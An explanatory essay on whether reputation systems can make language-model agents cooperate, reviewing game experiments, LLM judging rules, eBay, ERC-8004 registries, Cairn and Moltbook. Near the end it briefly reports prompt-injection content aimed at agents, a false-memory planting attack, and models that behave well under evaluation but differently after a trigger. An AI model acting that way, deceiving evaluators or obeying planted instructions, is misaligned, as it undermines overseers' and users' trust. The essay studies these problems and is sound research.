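An agent that can end a relationship can punish a cheat without punishing its other neighbours. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave eight agents this ability over 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00 and could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, agents could drop a randomly selected neighbour or add a randomly selected stranger, knowing what that agent had done in the round.

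In groups that mixed four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 at most 37%. In the densest network, the other agents still mostly kept their ties to the Phi3 agents. Agents there had an average of 6.5 neighbours out of a possible 7, so 26 of the 28 possible pairs had a tie. The two Phi3 agents belonged to 13 of the 28 possible pairs, and at least 11 of those 13 must have had a tie.

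Fardnia and colleagues found that when all eight agents used the same model, groups of cooperative models added ties, while groups of Gemma3, which cooperated less, lost them. They did not run a version with fixed ties, so their study can't show whether being able to drop partners made the agents more honest.

The study attributes the higher cooperation on one type of network to its random structure. But cooperation may simply have been cheaper there, because that network also started with the fewest ties, an average of 2.5 per agent. A cooperator with six defecting neighbours pays 30 cents a round and can afford only three rounds, whereas one with two can afford ten. An agent that can't afford to cooperate has to defect. The prompt also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time under a neutral prompt, 93% when told to maximise the group's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise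 their own.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that Fardnia and colleagues lack. In its system, RepuNet, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini start without ties, some with prosocial instructions and others with self-interested ones. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and scores it from −1 to 1. It also describes and scores its own reputation, and decides whether to gossip and whether to deal with the partner again.

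Ren and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows cooperation rates in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
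| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation collapsed among the agents in the last row, even though their network still changed over time. When agents had reputations, cooperators formed dense clusters and defectors became isolated. Being able to form and drop ties therefore seems to help language-model agents only if something makes them assess their partners.

Gossip added no more than four points, so most of the benefit came from agents' own experience, which makes RepuNet closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity. One reason may be that agents could drop a neighbour after hearing bad gossip but could form ties only with agents they had met, so gossip couldn't bring them new partners. Gossip would matter more in a marketplace, where a good review attracts strangers.

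The benefit may also come partly from the prompt. Having to describe its own reputation after every meeting regularly reminds an agent to behave well, and Ren and colleagues removed this reminder together with the scores for partners. Without a version that removes only one, it is hard to tell whether agents cooperated because partners would otherwise drop them.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward good news that humans don't have. But 85% of agents were taking part by the end, so the gossip may simply have been accurate. A better test would be whether agents also speak well of those that have cheated them.

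### How language models rate a donor

RepuNet's agents decide for themselves what conduct deserves a good reputation. Depending on the rule they apply, they may give a bad mark to a partner that refuses a known cheat. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less when the record included the information needed to judge such refusals, but they did not measure how the models judged the refusals.

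Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested how 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, judge people who help or refuse to help others. Each prompt described a person asking another, the donor, for something such as money or food, and said whether the donor helped. It also gave the model's existing opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and asked for a one-word rating of the donor. There were four cases, since the donor could help or refuse and the recipient could be good or bad. Pires and colleagues wrote 10,800 prompts for each case, varying the wording, the situation and the names, and calculated how often each model answered "good".

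When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally rated helpers good and refusers bad. When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping, but some usually rated refusal bad, as under image scoring, and others usually rated it good, as under simple standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved towards simple standing, so they made more use of the recipient's reputation. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

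Nearly all the models' ratings also changed with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the situation. The ratings were less consistent for vague requests, such as "Liam needs help", than when a person needed money to eat. A marketplace that uses a language model to rate sellers could have the same problem if the ratings depend on how buyers word their complaints.

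### Cooperation under the models' ratings

Pires and colleagues then used the ratings in a simulated population of 100 agents that play a donation game with b/c = 5, the same ratio as in the data market. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. All agents adopt the language model's ratings. The next table shows how much cooperation each rule produces when all agents share the same ratings. It includes shunning, under which a donor gets a good rating only for helping a recipient in good standing.

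| Judging rule | Models close to it or leaning towards it | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | Newer versions in most families | 75% |
| Image scoring | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Shunning | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part | 24% |

Most models fall between image scoring and simple standing, so their ratings would produce cooperation rates of roughly 50% to 75%. Small inconsistencies can lower the rate further. GPT-4o's ratings were close to simple standing but led to little cooperation, because it sometimes rated donors as good when they refused to help good recipients.

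The ranking changes when agents keep private opinions that may differ. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings then lead to almost no cooperation, because disagreements spread under stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings lead to more cooperation because they mostly depend on what the donor did, which observers can agree on even if they disagree about the recipient. Pires and colleagues did not simulate a population that uses several models. In an open market, rating services that run on different models could disagree even if they all saw the same events.

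Instructions can change a model's ratings, but not always usefully. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models they tested moved towards image scoring. When ratings are shared, image scoring is worse at maximising cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. The models apparently treated "maximise cooperation" as an instruction to approve of every cooperative act.

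These results depend on the assumption that people adopt a language model's opinion completely. Also, the prompts described people, so the models might judge a software seller by different standards.

### One bad member in a group

Some cooperation involves more than two parties, as in the public goods game described earlier. Suppose three data sellers maintain a common register of addresses. Each can contribute work that costs it 1, and each contribution produces R units of benefit, which the three share equally. If R is 2 and all three contribute, each earns 1 after costs, but each would rather leave the work to the others.

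Reputation is difficult to use in groups because a contributor can't help the good members without also helping the bad one. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for judging rules that solve this problem. Their observers consider a member's action, its standing and how many of its two partners are in good standing. This gives 12 cases, and a rule marks each one good or bad, so there are 4,096 possible rules.

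Wei and colleagues paired these with rules for when to contribute and checked which pairs were evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with any other strategy would earn less than the rest. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, they found 656 stable pairs with some cooperation. At R = 1.1, where cooperation brings much less, only 128 remained. All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt".

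The principle fixes the marks in five of the 12 cases. A member whose partners are both good gets a good mark for contributing and a bad one for refusing, whatever its own standing, which accounts for four cases. In the fifth, a good member with exactly one bad partner gets a good mark for refusing. In each of the other seven cases the mark can be good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. These seven include the cases with two bad partners, which rarely occur while most agents are in good standing.

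If one member free rides at R = 2, the other two can keep contributing and still earn 0.33 each. But the free rider would then earn 1.33, more than an honest member earns when everyone contributes, so others would have reason to imitate it. If the good members stop, they give up 0.33 each, and the free rider loses the 1.33 it would have earned.

This principle prevents more cooperation as groups grow. If 90% of agents are in good standing and groups form at random, a member of a group of three has only good partners 81% of the time. In a group of ten, that falls to 39%. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern of stability in groups of four, but a large group that can expel a bad member would probably do better to do so than to stop work.

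Groups can also get stuck in distrust. When agents interact in pairs and follow one of the leading eight rules, the share in good standing settles at the same level regardless of where it starts. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 rules have a tipping point. If too few agents are in good standing, a bad agent hardly ever meets the good partners it needs to restore its reputation, and almost all agents end up in bad standing. Reducing errors afterwards may not reverse the collapse. The danger is greatest when observers give undeserved bad marks much more often than undeserved good ones, so a market with group projects needs a way for agents with bad reputations to recover.

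### Forgiving judges and the price of cheating

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all 12 cases, 50 times each. With only a description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in nearly every case, much like image scoring. The researchers then tried two longer prompts, one summarising what the leading eight have in common and the other giving the aim as sustaining cooperation while resisting free riders. With either prompt, the models approved more often of refusing when both partners were bad. When exactly one was bad, they still approved of refusing in only a minority of cases.

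Wei and colleagues call the models overly forgiving. The models forgive the free rider by expecting others to keep supporting it, but they are strict with members that refuse. This seems at odds with the trend towards simple standing, although the earlier study used stories about pairs of people and this one used neutral labels for actions in a group.

If good members only sometimes stop contributing, free riding can earn more than contributing. The table compares what a member of a group of three earns per round by always contributing with what a known free rider earns if the other two keep contributing. The last column shows how often those two must stop to make free riding the worse choice in the long run, ignoring errors.

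| R | Honest member | Free rider, if the others carry on | The others must stop more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 25% of the time |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% of the time |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 86% of the time |

If members stopped only as often as the two models approved, free riding would therefore pay whenever R was 1.5 or less.

In the pairwise data market, a forgiving judge lowers the price of cheating by making it costly to refuse a cheat. A partner saves c by refusing, but it may lose a good mark worth δqb. Let u be the probability that the judge gives a good mark for helping a cheat and v the probability that it gives one for refusing. In a market where agents reward good marks, refusing pays only if

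(u − v)δqb < c

With the usual figures, u and v must differ by less than 44 percentage points, so a judge that approves of helping cheats 95% of the time must also approve of refusing them at least 51% of the time. Otherwise, self-interested partners will keep serving cheats. If only 30% of partners refused, a seller that skipped a check would save 1 and lose an average of 0.68 in later help.

Raising observability makes this problem worse. If every partner sees the marks, a good mark is worth 4.5 instead of 2.25, so partners have more reason to keep theirs, and the difference between u and v has to be below 22 points. A marketplace that improves its records but lets a lenient language model assign the marks could therefore reduce the penalty for cheating.

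An operator can avoid much of this by using the language model only to establish what happened. The model would read the complaint and the seller's log and decide whether the seller did the check. Ordinary code would then assign the mark under a fixed rule such as simple standing. The model's factual errors would still affect the marks, but its bias against approving justified refusals would not.

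## What deployed reputation systems show

Researchers set the value of a good reputation in the models and experiments described so far, but in a working market it depends on how much more buyers will pay a reputable seller. The best measurement of this premium comes from people trading on eBay.

### The price of a good name on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran a randomised experiment in real auctions. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He paired similar lots and randomly chose one from each pair to sell under his usual name. He sold the other under one of seven new identities he had created. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and he gave every buyer the same service.

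Across 198 pairs, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical lot of $15. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just below zero to nearly 19%.

Some of the premium may come from bidders' past dealings with Swanson rather than from his public rating. People who had already left feedback for him made up 24% of the bidders on his own lots, counting each bidder once per lot, but only 11% of those on the new identities' lots. Judging him from past dealings is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity.

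The premium is also roughly the most that a cheat could lose per sale, because an eBay seller with a ruined name could register again and start from zero. Suppose a dealer keeps a $15 payment without sending the cards and loses the whole premium as a result. If we ignore the value of the cards and the lower chance of a sale, the dealer is worse off after 13 more sales. A busy dealer makes that many in a week or two, so cheating would lose money if one fraud were enough to destroy a reputation.

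A second experiment suggests that one or two bad ratings do much less damage than that. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and gave each identity one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods did not match the description. They auctioned 35 more pairs. The sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and buyers' willingness to pay did not differ measurably. The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts with no history, which may have made them less believable. Resnick and colleagues think the most likely reason is that buyers never saw the complaints. eBay displayed the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and a buyer had to click to see more. The researchers cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it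 in 2003.

The buyers were missing useful information in sellers' past ratings. In a day of eBay sales from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints had trouble in 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating. Observability (q) therefore depends on what buyers look at, and a poor display can leave it close to zero even when the record is complete.

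### When nearly every rating is good

Sellers on eBay received negative feedback only 1% of the time. This could reflect good behaviour or rating inflation, in which scores rise although conduct does not improve, and the figure alone can't distinguish the two. Resnick and colleagues compare positive feedback to saying thank you, which suggests that some of it is courtesy. Buyers who also sell have another reason to rate generously, because the seller may give them a good rating in return, and eBay combines the ratings a person earns as a buyer and as a seller.

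Sellers have less incentive to be honest when cheated buyers leave no feedback or are too polite to complain. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback. In the data market, if marks last one round, a skipped check has to lead to a bad mark at least 22% of the time for honesty to be worthwhile. If only half of the cheated buyers leave feedback, more than 44% of those who do must give a bad mark.

### A public registry for agents

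ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identities and reputations of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to 13 May.

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives an agent, such as the data seller, a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the token, so a reputation belongs to the token and not necessarily to the program behind it. In the reputation registry, a buyer can post a score, with tags such as "uptime" for what it measures, and can link to proof of payment. The agent's owner and operators can't rate it, but any other address can, even if it has never bought anything.

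The validation registry is for independent checks. For example, a validator might put down a deposit and repeat the job, or supply a cryptographic proof. The standard, published by Ethereum, defines the interface for these checks but leaves the method open. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the three blockchains, so buyers of address checks lacked the part of the standard that could best help them.

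The table shows how agents and raters used the other two registries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 74% | 59% | 91% |
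| Ratings from flagged raters | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 16% | 78% | 87% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose wallets had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other wallets. A shared source may mean that one operator controls several raters, but it isn't proof, since a platform can fund the wallets of many independent users.

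Other evidence also suggests that many of the ratings are not from customers. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain did not link to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the type of transfer needed to pay in USDC, a digital dollar, through x402, a payment system for agents. At least 20,000 of the rated agents on Base had no valid file declaring a service. Some may have offered services through files that didn't follow the standard, but it is hard to see what customers could have bought from the rest.

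A few raters can also dominate the record for harmless reasons. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on one day. Only 628 of them had ratings. There were 980 ratings in total, from 197 addresses, and one address wrote 66% of them. That address rated 576 agents, almost entirely under tags for trust and "liveness", meaning whether an agent is running. Liu attributes most of this early activity to automated monitoring.

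The registries have grown since then. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. It finds patterns consistent with "airdrop farming", in which people open many accounts to collect free tokens. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations but little activity. A later live count by the tracking site ASPERN shows 911,582 ratings, with 34% from ten addresses. It also shows that 92% of rated agents have exactly one rater. A tracker's running total is weaker evidence than a documented dataset, but it gives no sign that ratings now come from a wider range of addresses.

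### What a cheap rating does to the threshold

Anyone can read the ratings in these registries, but they give a seller a reason to be honest only to the extent that honest sellers are more likely than cheats to get good ones. Posting a rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. If a seller can have good ratings posted for a fraction of a cent each, it can skip the check and keep its good reputation. The ratings are then almost no evidence of how the seller behaves.

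The scores are hard to interpret. Under the tag "review", some raters on Ethereum apparently used a scale up to 5 and others up to 100, while some entries on Base record revenue. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

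Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, medians instead of averages, and a cost of rating that rises with the rating's influence. They also recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task. This would exclude people who never bought anything, but someone who bought an address check would still have to find out whether the seller opened the file.

### Ratings that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a reputation service built with some of these problems in mind. An agent can look up a data source, a tool or another agent before using it and leave a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score s from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight w, which is 1 if the rater used what it rated and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

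For each rated agent, Cairn keeps two totals, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. A new rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Between ratings, both totals drift back towards 1, losing half of any excess every three days. Cairn then calculates

average = α/(α + β)

confidence = (α + β − 2)/(α + β + 1)

reputation = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

The data seller's reputation might develop like this, with every rating at full weight.

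| | α | β | Average | Confidence | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seller | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After three perfect ratings in quick succession | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Three days later, with no new ratings | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| After one rating of 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The confidence term limits the effect of any one rating, so a single malicious customer can't ruin a new seller. It also favours busy sellers. A seller that receives one perfect rating a day never scores above about 0.72, however long it trades, while an equally good seller with more customers scores higher.

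Bad reputations fade just as quickly. A seller with ten ratings of 0 falls to 0.18, but after two weeks without new ratings it is back at 0.49, almost level with a newcomer. Fading is useful when a seller has repaired a broken service. How much a bad reputation punishes a seller depends on how often it trades, because it could lose thousands of sales in two weeks or only one.

### Testing Cairn against dishonest raters

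Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where agents chose a partner, used it and rated it. Some agents always gave wrong answers, some rated every partner 0, and some formed cliques whose members served and praised only one another. The formula was the same except that it needed more evidence to reach a given confidence.

For agents that failed some of the time and had honest raters, Cairn's scores differed from the true success rates by only 0.017 on average. False ratings did little harm as long as most raters were honest. But when slanderers approached half the population, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. It also failed to detect cliques once they were no longer a minority. If the flagged raters on Base are coordinated, a system like Cairn would fail there unless it excluded them first.

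Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. Chard and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which penalises both missed culprits and false accusations and equals 1 when there are none. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with better reputations. It fell to 0.07 when they refused everyone below a cutoff, because agents stopped dealing with the suspects, so no new evidence arrived and the old evidence faded. A marketplace that lets buyers avoid bad sellers therefore still needs someone to test those sellers occasionally.

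In 95% of simulated runs, Cairn detected agents that began well and then turned bad. These agents lost most of their customers, returned as the evidence against them faded, and then failed again. But none of the agents changed its conduct in response to its reputation, so the tests measure how well Cairn detects bad agents, not whether it makes agents behave better. Raters could also see immediately whether a job had succeeded, which the buyer of an address check can't do.

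Cairn's live service had collected 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Chard and colleagues tested whether a search for a task would find the tool that an agent had used for it. That tool was among the first five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, so warnings were recorded but hard to find, as on eBay.

### Moltbook

The largest test of Cairn's ratings took place on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote on each other's contributions, and votes add up to a public score called karma. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

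Chard and colleagues took the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model rate about three comments by each. On average, 73% of the agents scored above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. A second model rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated strongly with the first model's (r = 0.85). But two language models may share biases, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is right.

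An agent's rating had almost no relationship with its karma on Moltbook. Median karma was 117 among low-rated agents and 116 among high-rated ones. Karma seems to measure popularity, and a newcomer looking for a competent partner would learn practically nothing from it.

*MoltNet* (2026) nevertheless followed 148,000 agents on the site for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced those norms on others. This is the closest thing to sanctioning that anyone has measured in a large population of deployed agents. But karma rewards push agents towards whatever is popular, which may have little to do with competence or honesty.

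Reciprocity was less evident. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that mutual interaction was suppressed, even though agents formed close-knit communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes the engagement as "fast but shallow", with a lot of duplicated or templated text. These studies measure who replies to whom. Replying takes an agent very little effort and may not benefit the recipient, so a lack of mutual replies doesn't show that agents would fail to return help that required a sacrifice.

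It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is the agents' own, since an agent that scolds a rule-breaker may be following its owner's instructions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as a site with no human users in the loop, but people still design the agents and write their prompts and goals. *Structural Divergence* therefore treats Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI, and warns that some patterns on the site may come from those human choices or from the platform.

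### Ability, honesty and cooperation

These systems mostly record information about ability. A "liveness" score on ERC-8004 shows that a seller's program is running, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good address check. Cairn's standard categories include accuracy, speed, cost and reliability, but not honesty. Raters on Moltbook did score good faith, but low-rated agents still averaged 0.73 for it, compared with 0.23 for reasoning quality. The usual complaints about these agents were low effort and self-promotion. A low rating on Moltbook is therefore mainly a reason to reduce epistemic trust in an agent.

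Evidence about honesty is rarer and often indirect. Complaints on eBay ranged from slow shipping, which may just be disorganisation, to sellers who cashed a cheque and never sent the goods. Cairn gives its lowest score to content written to slip instructions to the agent reading it, and found 18 such attempts on Moltbook. Non-delivery and slipped instructions are visible in the transaction itself. Cairn's automatic raters would probably miss misconduct that isn't, such as a skipped address check, because they score an excerpt of the result right after the job.

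No deployed reputation system has yet been shown to make artificial agents cooperate more. The studies of ERC-8004 describe its records, and the work on Cairn and Moltbook measures ratings and interactions, but none compares agents' conduct with and without a reputation at stake. In the eBay experiment, Swanson gave the same service under every name, so it measured what buyers pay for a reputation but did not test whether having one improves a human seller's conduct. Cooperation among deployed agents does not prove that reputation is working either. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that one developer's agents had helped one another without any reputation system.

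To test the effect of visible ratings, a marketplace could tell a random half of its sellers that future buyers will see their ratings, and hide the ratings of the other half. It could then anonymously hire sellers from both groups to check lists that contain known errors. If the first group found more of the errors, visible ratings would have improved the work. Giving both groups some announced tests, as described earlier, would help show whether the difference came from willingness or ability.

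## Whether reputation can bind language-model agents

Even if a marketplace ran such a test with accurate ratings, the sellers might not respond. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that language-model agents lack the properties that allow reputation to discipline people. They describe reputation as a feedback loop with eight preconditions. In their view, people meet these conditions because each person has a single, lasting body that can suffer and can't be copied.

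### Eight preconditions and four features

The table applies each precondition to the seller in the data market and lists the features of language-model agents that, according to Hu and colleagues, prevent it from being met.

| Precondition | What it means for the seller | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The seller that buyers rated is the one that trades later | Swappable parts, free copying |
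| Behavioural continuity | Its past checks are a guide to its next ones | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Iteration | The same seller keeps trading | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Memory | The seller and the market both remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others can find out what it did | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | It minds losing its good name and acts accordingly | Detachable memory, free copying |
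| Costly identity | It can't cheaply take a new name | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Other sellers learn from its punishment | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory store, tools and the code that connects them. Its owner can replace any of these without changing the agent's name, so a seller may earn its ratings with one model and do the next job with a cheaper one. Its persona can also change, since the prompt largely sets it. Hu and colleagues cite one experiment in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and another in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up a model's drift from its trained character.

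A language-model agent's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so anything it learns from a punishment has to be in its current context or in external notes, which the owner can delete and an attacker can forge. One attack planted false memories in agents with a success rate of 98%. An owner can also delete a punished agent and start an identical one within seconds, at almost no cost.

Hu and colleagues compare rating a language-model agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose identity states may not share memories. They think reputation can do harm as well as fail, because a high score encourages buyers to delegate riskier work and shifts blame from the agent's owner to the score. An agent can also complete thousands of small jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on a large one.

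Hu and colleagues support this case with three formal results about easily created and fake identities. All three are real obstacles, but they limit reputation less than Hu and colleagues suggest.

### The dues that newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a large population of players who meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of each name, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed cheat from a real newcomer. If players treat newcomers well, a cheat can defect, change its name and start again.

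Players could deter this by all defecting forever once anyone defects, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay dues" instead. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. Newcomers cooperate with each other, and one that follows the rule counts as established after one round.

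Suppose agents in the data market follow this rule and a tenth of them leave each round. Two honest agents earn 4 each, a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner, and the partner gets −1. Let d be the probability that an established agent collects dues from a newcomer. A cheat that rejoins meets an established agent nine times in ten and then earns −1 instead of 4 with probability d, so it loses 4.5d on average. It also misses its own chance to collect dues, which is worth 0.1d. Since it has a 90% chance of still being in the market, cheating and rejoining costs it

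0.9 × 4.6d = 4.14d

It saved 1 by skipping the check, so cheating stops paying once d is above about 24%. The next table shows expected lifetime earnings.

| Newcomers pay dues | Honest agent | Agent that cheats and takes a new name every round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 24% of the time | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| 50% of the time | 38.2 | 27.5 |
| Always | 36.4 | 5.0 |

Friedman and Resnick show that a large degree of cooperation can survive even when players can change names at will. Hu and colleagues incorrectly cite them as proving that it collapses. With Friedman and Resnick's own payoffs and the same turnover, players still get about 95% of what full cooperation would give them. Friedman and Resnick also show that no equilibrium does much better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, and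 the least wasteful way to achieve that is to transfer payoff from newcomers to established players.

They assume that a defection becomes public at once and that players meet at random. Both assumptions are doubtful for software agents. If the data seller could skip checks for four rounds before anyone noticed, it would still profit if newcomers paid dues only in their first round, so the dues would have to last longer. In an open marketplace, an owner can also send its new agent to trade with its own established agent, so that the dues cost the owner nothing.

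### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many identities to influence a system. For example, fake customers can praise a seller that has never served anyone. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts, John Douceur showed in 2002 that nobody can rule out such attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

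Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except a trivial one that doesn't distinguish between agents. A function is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged. A seller with a poor score can exploit this by registering a fake counterpart of every agent in the market and repeating every recorded deal among the fakes. The record then has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the fake copy of the best seller the same score as the original.

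Hu and colleagues conclude that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for language-model agents. But Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result concerns global scores, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Cheng and Friedman also found Sybil-proof asymmetric functions, which a buyer can use to calculate scores from its own position in the network. The buyer can then distinguish the fake half of the market from the real one, because the buyer has never dealt with anyone in the fake half.

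Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Anduin* on payments through x402, the payment system for agents. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service it knows. Two other customers of that service have also used a data seller that is new to the buyer. One paid $8 to each of the two businesses, and the other paid $1 to each. In the strictest version of Anduin, trust flows from the buyer to the translation service, then to its other customers, and from them to the data seller. Each payment limits how much trust can pass along it. All of the trust must first pass through the buyer's $4 payment, so the data seller scores 4. A looser version raises the buyer's limit when several customers use the same seller, and gives a score of 8.

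An attacker can invent any number of customers for a fake seller, but they affect its score only if they pay real money to businesses the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed the amount spent there. Reaching first place for all 813 buyers in their test would cost $8,259 under the looser version, a fifth of what those buyers had spent. If the ranking only counted shared customers, the same attack would cost $358. With either method, the top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next for about 23% of buyers.

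These costs are less reassuring for an individual buyer. Putting a fake seller in first place for the biggest spender would cost an attacker $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. Ramji and colleagues also calculate each seller's score separately, so the same fake customers could promote a hundred fake sellers for little more than the extra transaction fees. If buyers caught one, another would already have a good rating. Stannat and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of flow-based scores: no fake can outscore its creator, but many fakes can each get a moderate score and together obtain far more than the attacker contributed.

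Payments are also weak evidence of quality. The proof covers a fake seller that no honest customer has ever paid, but it doesn't cover a seller that served customers well for a month and then stopped opening their files. A buyer pays for an address check before it can discover the cheating, so Anduin counts the payment in the seller's favour.

### Predicting conduct and deterring cheating

A reputation record can help a buyer even if it does not change the seller's behavior. Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, covers tools and data sources as well as agents. A rating cannot motivate a database to improve, but an agent that reads the rating can choose another database.

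A buyer can predict how a seller will perform only if the market keeps records of the seller's past work and the seller stays similar enough for those records to be relevant. The seller doesn't have to remember anything, respond to the threat of sanctions or learn from what happens to other sellers, and the prediction is useful even if the next round is the last. It also matters less that sellers can easily change names, provided the market excludes fake ratings. A buyer learns nothing from a new name, but an established seller's good record is no less accurate because new names are easy to get.

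A seller's record predicts less when its parts can be swapped, but it may still be useful. Suppose a seller has succeeded on 90% of its lists, the market average is 50%, and each week there is a 5% chance that the owner replaces the seller's model with an average one. A buyer with no newer ratings should then expect a success rate of 83% after four weeks and 61% after half a year, still just above the 60% that made hiring worthwhile in the earlier example. Hu and colleagues are right that silent updates make a record lag behind an agent's current performance, but they go too far in calling reputation "meaningless" for agents that change.

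Their stronger objection is that an agent can change its behavior deliberately. They cite experiments in which models behaved well during evaluation and differently after a trigger, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed. This affects moral trust more than epistemic trust, because an agent can hide its willingness to cheat but can't pass a hard, verified test without some way to do the work.

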